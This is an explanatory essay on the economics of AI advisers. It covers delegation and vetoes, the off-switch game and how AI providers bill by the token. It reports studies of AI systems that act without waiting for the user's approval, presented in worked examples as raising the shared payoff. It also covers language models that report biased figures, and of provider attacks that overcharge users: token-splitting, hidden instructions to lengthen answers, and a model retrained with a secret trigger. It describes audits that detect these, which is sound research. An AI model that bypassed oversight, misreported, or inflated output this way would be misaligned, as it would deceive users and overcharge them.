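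Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2014), in *Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints*, reach a stronger conclusion for a principal who buys from several suppliers. Each supplier knows its own costs but cannot report them in full because communication is costly. Schemes in which the principal sets production do strictly worse than schemes that leave production decisions to the suppliers. In the best schemes, the suppliers also exchange as much information as possible directly with one another. The paper gives conditions under which the suppliers should release this information gradually over several rounds.

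The limit on messages may come from time as well as money. In Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2008), *Mechanism Design with Limited Communication*, a production deadline leaves time for only a finite number of messages. An intermediate version, Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2012), shows that the principal can separate the incentive problem from the communication problem. She replaces each supplier's true cost with a "virtual" cost that includes the extra profit the supplier earns from its private knowledge. She then looks for the best scheme that the available messages allow.

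In *Centralization Versus Delegation and the Value of Communication*, Reichelstein (1987) finds that with a single informed agent, delegation without communication matches the best scheme possible with full reports only in special cases. The uniform email example is one such case, provided the user sets the right cap and payments.

In Blume, Deimen and Inoue (2020), *Information Processing*, the informed player writes the contract and the other player acts. The contract has a limited number of clauses, each fixing an action for a range of states. The players rely on free talk for the remaining states.

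In the email example with b = 0.2, a single clause could fix the tone at 0.70 for all states between 0.26 and 0.74. The adviser then needs free messages only to tell states below 0.26 from states above 0.74. These two ranges are so far apart that exaggerating would move the user's action further from what the adviser wants. The user's loss is 0.0313, about half what it is under free talk, even though the clause imposes the adviser's preferred tone. The adviser's loss falls from 0.1008 to 0.0329.

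Blume and colleagues prove that, in the uniform case, the best contracts always use clauses to separate the ranges of states that the players talk about. The closer the players' interests are, the more they leave to communication. The contract is enforceable only if a third party can later check which state occurred within the ranges the contract covers.

### An adviser that takes no money

Immorlica and colleagues assume that the user can veto anything that affects her payoff. Nobody in their game can pay the adviser for candid reports, but a developer could build the payments into training. A reward that falls by 0.4 for each unit of claimed formality would offset a bias of 0.2, just as the payments did. Because this would use no money, there would be no reason to stop at a cutoff, but the developer would need to know the bias.

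Selling information in pieces mainly protects an adviser that wants to be paid, so it matters less here.

Dessein finds that a principal who delegates is typically worse off keeping a veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Suppose the adviser drafts each email, but the user can instead send a standard email with a tone of 0.5. If the adviser writes at ω + 0.2, where ω is the right tone, she can infer from a draft at 0.6 that the right tone is 0.4, so she sends the standard email because it is closer. The adviser will anticipate the veto and change its drafts, and she can no longer infer the right tone from them.

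The effort of editing can benefit the user even if she never edits, because it can take the place of a promise to leave the adviser's draft alone. Correcting a draft at ω + 0.2 would gain her 0.04. If the effort of reviewing and editing it outweighs that gain, she will leave it alone even though she has the right to change it. The adviser can count on this, so it writes what it prefers, and her loss is the same as under full delegation.

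The analysis so far assumes that the adviser's payoff depends on which email the user sends. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, it depends only on the transcript. If the adviser's payoff is highest for drafts that are 0.2 too formal, it will write one whether or not the user edits it. A user who knows this can subtract 0.2 and lose only the effort of editing. Delegation is then worse than communication whenever editing takes less effort than 0.04. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested behaved more like this adviser, since they typically reported the true number plus their bias.

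The veto may weaken as AI systems take on more tasks. Immorlica and colleagues mention a system that rejects some job applicants without human input. They suggest economists could still treat these rejections as the user's action, carried out through a sign-off policy she controls, but that it may become more natural to model the system as having some power to act.

### Waiting for approval

A veto has an effect only if the AI system waits for the user's answer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, examines when it would wait. In the game, the AI system can carry out an action, shut itself off, or wait for the user to allow or stop the action. Both players receive the same payoff, so there is no bias, but each may know something the other does not.

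In one example, a user wants to delete files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The AI system has written either legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0, and only the system knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Running modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, because it crashes the computer, and 5 on version 2.0. Doing nothing is worth 0.

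If the system always waits, the user's best rule is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the system runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. The system bypasses the user on legacy code because a mistake there does little harm, and because she can then infer from its waiting that the code is modern.

A single free message would solve this problem. The system could report which kind of code it had written and wait every time, which would raise the average payoff by 0.25, to 2. If communicating reduced the payoff by more than that, the two of them would do better without it, and the system would go back to running legacy code without asking.

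Garber and colleagues prove that more communication does not always make an AI system defer more. The next example adapts the one in their proof. Three payoffs are changed to make the result strict, because with the original payoffs, always waiting would do equally well when there are two messages. The system observes X, Y or Z and the user observes 1, 2, 3 or 4, with all twelve combinations equally likely. The table shows the payoff if the action goes ahead. Otherwise the payoff is 0.

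| User observes | System observes X | System observes Y | System observes Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the system should always wait. The user allows the action only when she observes 4, and the average payoff is 30/12, or 2.5. If the system acted on its own after Z, the average would be slightly lower, at 29/12.

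If the system can now send one of two messages, it should use them to distinguish X from Y, because confusing those two does the most harm. The user can then allow the action in cases 1 and 4 after X, and in cases 2 and 4 after Y. That leaves no message for Z. If the system waited after Z and sent the message for Y, the user would sometimes allow the action when she should stop it, and sometimes stop it when she should allow it. The best average if the system always waits is 38/12. If it acts without asking after Z, the average is 39/12, or 3.25. One bit of communication has made both players better off, but the system now acts without asking the user a third of the time.

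With three messages, the system can report exactly what it observed, so it can go back to always waiting, and the average payoff rises to 43/12, or about 3.58. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal whenever the system can report everything it has observed. The loss of deference comes from a channel that is useful but too narrow for a full report. Communication costs can lead the players to choose such a channel. If a system with two messages cost them 0.4 and one with three cost 0.8, they would choose two, for a net payoff of 2.85 rather than 2.78.

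Limits on the user's messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues also construct a game in which the system waits less often when the user can tell it less.

Acting without approval raises the shared payoff in all these examples, so a user who cared only about that payoff would not object. Garber and colleagues are concerned that the payoff may leave out some of what people want, in which case being able to stop the system has value that the payoff does not include. They also assume that asking the user does not lower the payoff. In the file example, when the code is modern, waiting gives a payoff 2.5 higher than running it at once or shutting down. If the user's effort in answering lowered the payoff by more than that, the system would have no reason to ask her even when the code is modern.

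## Paying an AI provider by the token

The user pays the *provider*, the firm that runs the language model and bills her, rather than the model itself. Immorlica and colleagues assume that nobody can pay an AI adviser, but providers respond to payment and control much of what the adviser does. The provider chooses which model to run, can add instructions that the user never sees, and counts the tokens. An adviser with no preference for long answers may therefore still give them if its provider earns more that way.

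### What each kind of bill rewards

Providers mostly charge by the token or by the month. Suppose an answer has n tokens and each one costs the provider g to generate. At a price of p per token, the provider's margin on the answer is

(p − g) × n,

which grows with length as long as the price exceeds the cost. Under a subscription, let F be the share of the monthly fee that falls on one answer. The margin is then

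F − g × n,

which shrinks with length.

For example, at a price of $50 per million tokens and an assumed generation cost of $20 per million, a 1,000-token answer brings in 5 cents and costs the provider 2 cents, for a margin of 3 cents. Doubling the answer's length doubles the margin to 6 cents. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and receives 400 answers also pays 5 cents per answer, but doubling the length of her answers cuts the provider's margin on each from 3 cents to 1 cent.

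The user limits both tendencies, because she stops consulting an adviser that is not worth what she pays. To see how much room this leaves the provider, take the earlier example of an honest adviser who charges 0.01 per bit. Assume that each bit costs the provider 0.004, and compare the price per bit with a flat fee of 0.02 per answer. (The figures are an original calculation.)

| Bill | Length of answer | Provider's margin | User's net gain | Combined gain |
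|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per bit | 8 bits, the provider's choice | 0.0480 | 0.0033 | 0.0513 |
| Flat fee of 0.02 | 1 bit, the provider's choice | 0.0160 | 0.0425 | 0.0585 |
| Either | 2 bits | 0.0120 | 0.0581 | 0.0701 |

The user and the provider would have the largest combined gain from a two-bit answer. A provider paid by the bit lengthens the answer until the user pays nearly as much as it is worth to her. A provider paid a flat fee leaves out the second bit, which would cost it 0.004 and is worth 0.0156 to the user. She could get that bit by asking a follow-up question at no extra charge, which gives the provider a reason to limit how many messages a subscriber can send.

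A rival that offered two-bit answers would attract both users if they could compare what each service costs for the same task. Some buyers do compare. Willison (2026) relays a benchmarking firm's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost less than half as much per coding task as Claude Fable 5, with the same score. Both models were listed at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Emergent's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* and OpenAI's own price list, so the difference must come mainly from how many tokens each model used. OpenAI advertises that it trained Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens, so competition can counteract the incentive in the margin formula.

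### Current prices and hidden reasoning

Input tokens are the text a model reads, and output tokens are the text it writes. The next table shows the prices listed in OpenAI's *Flagship models* in late November 2026 and the resulting output charge for a 300-token answer.

| Model | Per million input tokens | Per million output tokens | 300-token answer | Same answer after 3,000 tokens of reasoning |
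|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | 1.5 cents | 16.5 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 0.3 cents | 3.3 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | 0.15 cents | 1.65 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.015 cents | 0.165 cents |

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its newer model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version cost $10 and $50.

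The last column of the table matters because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI does not show this text to API users, but bills it as output. OpenAI says an easy problem may take a few hundred tokens of reasoning and a hard one tens of thousands. The figures of 3,000 and 300 tokens come from a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*. In that example, 91% of the output charge is for text the user cannot read. *Reasoning Tokens* describes the same billing rule at OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models.

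The user can limit the cost by capping the number of output tokens. OpenAI recommends that users new to its reasoning models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer, which would cost at most $1.25 with GPT-6 Astra. If the reasoning uses up all the tokens allowed, the user pays for them and gets no answer.

A long answer can also raise the cost of the rest of the conversation, because the model rereads earlier turns as input. With GPT-6 Astra, a 1,000-token answer costs 5 cents when the model writes it and up to 1 cent more at each later turn. OpenAI's discount for recently processed text can reduce the charge at each later turn to 0.1 cents.

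Subscribers don't see these charges. According to Emergent, Anthropic's Pro plan costs $20 a month and its Max plan costs $100 or $200. At list prices, $20 buys 500,000 output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2, or about 150 answers of 3,300 tokens. The two kinds of billing overlap, since OpenAI charges some business customers by the token for using ChatGPT.

### More tokens for the same text

Economists call it *moral hazard* when one party takes actions that another pays for but cannot observe. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, identify this problem in how providers report token counts. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character, so the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. The provider knows which tokens the model generated, but the user sees only the text and the tokens the provider reports.

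In the paper's example, a user asks for the oldest city in the world and the model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". At the earlier price of $50 and cost of $20 per million tokens, a million such answers should cost users $100 and earn the provider a margin of $60. If the provider reports four tokens each time, users pay $200. The provider's cost is still $40, so its margin rises to $160.

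Competition can make this worse. A provider could advertise a price 20% below a rival's and report 25% more tokens. It would collect the same amount for each answer but look cheaper, so it would attract more users.

One safeguard would be to make providers disclose the probability the model gave to each possible next token. Models often choose only from the most likely tokens, such as the smallest set whose combined probability reaches 95%. A reported token outside that set cannot have come from the model, so the user could dispute it.

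Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest division of a text that passes this check is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But a dishonest provider can still overcharge without finding it. The researchers' procedure splits a few tokens, runs the model once to check that the result is plausible, and reports the true tokens if it is not.

They tested the procedure on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. With the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it overcharged users by up to 11.2% when the model chose from tokens covering 99% of the probability. The figure fell to 1.8% at a threshold of 95% and 0.28% at 90%. The provider still made a net gain after paying for the check. The method works when the provider runs the model at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its word choices more varied and suits creative writing.

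### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character, which the user can count for herself. They show that charging for characters is essentially the only way to remove the incentive to misreport if the bill is the sum of the prices of individual tokens. If two ways of dividing the same text into tokens had different prices, the provider would gain by reporting the more expensive one, so the price must depend on the text alone. Since every character is a valid token, the price of any text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. Those prices could differ between characters, but the simplest version charges the same for each.

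A provider that switched to charging by the character would keep its average margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. If a token averages four characters, $50 per million tokens becomes $12.50 per million characters. A million answers of "Damascus", which has eight letters, would then cost $100 however the provider divides the word into tokens.

Charging by the character transfers some risk to the provider, whose computing costs still depend on tokens. If generating a million tokens costs $30 and an answer averages only two characters per token, the provider earns $25 per million tokens and loses money. In the experiments with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, between 5.9% and 7.6% of answers failed to make a profit under character pricing, depending on the provider's original margin. These answers had unusually few characters per token, such as those in languages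 other than English. A provider might respond by neglecting those languages, but it would also have a reason to develop models that need fewer tokens for the same text.

Charging by the character does not help with hidden reasoning, because the user cannot count characters she never receives. In the example of 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, she could check only the 9% of the bill that pays for the answer.

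### Testing whether the count is honest

An independent auditor could check the token count without changing the price. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes an audit in which the auditor sends the provider a series of prompts and has access to the model's next-token probabilities. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to produce exactly that text, and subtracts this estimate from the reported count to get a difference, E. For an honest provider, E varies from answer to answer but averages zero.

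The test works like a series of bets against the provider's honesty. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λE after each answer, where λ sets the size of the bet and must be small enough that the stake never becomes negative. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair and the stake does not grow on average, which makes it a *martingale*. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the auditor flags the provider when the stake exceeds 20.

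For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the researchers set λ at 0.07. If the provider added exactly three tokens to every answer, with no other variation, the stake would grow by 21% with each answer and pass 20 at the 16th. With one added token per answer, passing 20 would take 45 answers. Random variation in E makes detection slower and less predictable.

In the experiments, the audit detected dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers, and it never flagged an honest provider in 150 audits of each. All the providers were simulated, and a real one would be harder to audit. Anyone can obtain the probabilities of a published model, but for other models the provider would have to grant access or a regulator would have to require it. The auditor can also use bills that customers have saved, so a provider cannot escape detection just by becoming honest once an audit begins.

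### Making the answer itself longer

A provider can also make the model write more and then count the tokens correctly. It gains p − g from each extra token, which it has to generate, compared with p from a token that exists only on the bill. But an audit that checks the count against the text will find nothing wrong.

Character pricing does not stop this either, because longer text has more characters. At four characters per token and $12.50 per million characters, every extra million tokens still brings in $50. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their proposal.

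Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways of lengthening answers on four openly available models. The simplest adds a hidden instruction to explain more. Others change the question before it reaches the model, feed the model an optimised numerical input that corresponds to no words, or retrain the model to write at length when the input contains a secret trigger. The researchers used 500 multiple-choice science questions, measured how often the final answer was right, and used GPT-5.6 to judge whether a sample of the responses read naturally.

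| Method | Correct answers | Natural responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 98.5% |
| Hidden instruction to explain more | 79.8% | 97.0% |
| Optimised text before the question | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Background text after the question, written by a smaller model | 77.3% | 97.0% |
| Optimised numerical input | 71.4% | 56.5% |
| Retraining with a secret trigger | 77.3% | 25.0% |

Every method made the average response more than 10.2 times as long on every model. Splitting tokens as Artola Velasco and colleagues describe multiplied the token count by only 1.3 to 1.5. A hidden instruction is therefore the easiest method for a provider to use and one of the hardest for a user to notice.

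The largest increase, by a factor of 720, reflects the questions more than what a typical user would pay. No response could exceed 4,096 tokens, so the normal responses in that case must have averaged fewer than six tokens. A user who asks for a report already gets a long answer, and a provider could not make it ten times longer without her noticing. The accuracy figures also cover only the final choice, not the time a user spends finding it in a much longer text.

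### Asking for more to see what happens

The user cannot tell from length alone whether a provider has interfered, because she does not know how long the answer would otherwise have been. Chen and colleagues get around this by using the fact that once something has made a model write at length, a further push adds much less. They attribute this to the model's probability of ending its response, which drops sharply after the first intervention and has little further to fall.

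Their audit sends each of 20 questions to the service twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer response. A question scores 2 if the request doesn't lengthen the response, 1 if it lengthens the response by up to about 60%, and 0 if it lengthens it by more. The auditor flags the service if the three highest scores total at least 3.

For example, if the request lengthens a normal response from 100 tokens to 300, the question scores 0. If a hidden instruction has already lengthened the response to 1,000 tokens, and the request only raises this to 1,200, the question scores 1. Three scores of 1 are enough to flag the service.

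A provider might try to avoid detection by interfering with only some requests. Averaged over all rates of interference from 0% to 100%, the audit flagged the service 85.1% of the time. Using 50 questions raised this to 94.4%. False alarms averaged below 2% for each of three ordinary configurations, although the rate for one model reached 7.3% when its provider had only told it to be a helpful assistant. If the provider recognised the requests for longer responses and stopped interfering only with those, the difference in length would be even smaller and the evidence against it stronger.

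### What real providers have done

These experiments show what a provider could do, but there is much less evidence about what providers actually do. Chen and colleagues ran their audit on 15 third-party services that offer access to OpenAI's models, and flagged seven. They stress that this does not prove that any of the seven deliberately lengthens its answers, because they could not see how the services were set up.

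The detailed results give further reasons for caution. Six of the seven flagged services scored 3 out of 6, the lowest score that triggers a flag. All four services advertising the older model GPT-4o mini scored 0, while seven of the ten advertising models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 were flagged. The difference may therefore lie partly in the models.

Hidden reasoning is one possible explanation, since OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 as a reasoning model and counts reasoning as output. Suppose a model uses 500 reasoning tokens on a question and writes a 50-token answer. If the request for more raises the answer to 300 tokens, total output grows by only 45%, and the question scores 1 even though nobody has interfered. Chen and colleagues assume that users can see all the output they pay for, which may not be true of these services. But the model cannot be the whole explanation, because two services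 advertising the same version of GPT-5.6 scored 3 and 0.

Chen and colleagues also define interference broadly, to include any undisclosed step that increases billable output, even if the provider takes it to improve quality. Long answers may also result from training on human preferences rather than from any attempt to raise the bill.

Other audits that Chen and colleagues cite come closer to showing misconduct. These audits found that some commercial gateways had silently replaced the advertised model with another, and that bills deviated from the correct amount by up to 62.8%. The gateways are intermediaries, so the findings are not evidence about the companies that develop the models. Artola Velasco and colleagues identify no provider that has split tokens to raise a bill. They argue that the risk deserves attention because firms in other industries have broken rules when the incentive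 was strong, and because smaller providers have less reputation to lose.

### Paying for quality instead of length

A provider can also raise its margin by lowering g, the cost of generating a token, for example by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. This raises the margin under both token pricing and subscriptions. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study a user who responds by tying payment to the quality of the answer.

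In this game, the user first announces the terms, and the provider then chooses which model to run. The user sees a rough signal of quality at no cost, such as the length of the answer or whether a few tests pass. For each possible signal, the terms state whether she will pay for a closer inspection and how much the provider will receive. She cannot fine the provider, so the lowest payment is zero.

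Inspection can cost the user as much as she gains from it. Suppose a provider can run a free model whose answers are worthless or a model that costs 1 to run and gives answers worth 2. The user's signal about the answer is uninformative, but she can pay 1 to find out which model the provider used. The provider has no reason to run the better model unless she inspects. If she does, she can pay the provider 1 for a good answer and nothing for a bad one, and the payment of 1 just covers the cost of the better model. After paying for both the answer and the inspection, she gains 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, although the better model creates a surplus of 1 before the cost of inspection.

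Inspecting only some of the time seems to solve this. She could inspect one answer in ten and pay 10 whenever she finds a good one. The provider would still expect to receive 1, and her gain would be 2 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Inspecting one answer in a hundred and paying 100 would increase her gain further. Saig and colleagues prove that there is often no best contract of this kind, because she can always inspect less and promise more. In practice, few users could make such large payments, and few providers would accept the risk.

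Saig and colleagues therefore consider contracts in which an inspection can never raise the payment. In the example, this rule removes the whole benefit of random inspection. If the user inspects half the time, the free model goes undetected half the time, so she must pay 2 per acceptable or uninspected answer to make the better model worthwhile for the provider. She would then lose 0.5 on average. They show that random inspection can still help under this rule in other cases.

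A useful rough signal lets the user inspect more selectively. Saig and colleagues calculated the best contract for three OpenAI models, using the models' answers to 805 prompts. The rough signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and inspecting an answer meant paying people to compare it with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Saig and colleagues assumed that an answer was worth $2 to the user if people preferred it to GPT-4 Turbo's.

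Under the best contract, the user pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. She inspects every short answer and pays $0.47 if it wins the comparison, or nothing if it doesn't. The provider then does best by running GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. The user gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that does not adapt inspection to the signal.

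This contract pays the most for a short answer, which reverses the incentive in token pricing. It works because the cheaper GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, so a short answer was some evidence of the better model. In the calculation, the provider can only choose which model to use. A provider that could also instruct the cheapest model to write more could collect $0.03 for every answer without any risk of inspection, so the contract would have to account for that.

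Saig and colleagues also studied coding, where the user can run a few tests on the provider's work before deciding whether to run more. When tests are cheap, she should run more after the work passes all the initial tests, to confirm that it deserves the payment. When tests are more expensive, she should run more only if the work fails all the initial tests, and when they are expensive enough, she should not run any more.

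Finding the best contract is NP-hard in general, but efficient methods exist when the provider has only a few models to choose from, or when the goal is to make it run the most expensive model and the second evaluation is independent of the first. Users' lack of bargaining power may be a greater obstacle. A large healthcare company might be able to negotiate payment by results, but most users have to accept the provider's prices and could get such a contract only if a provider offered it to attract customers.
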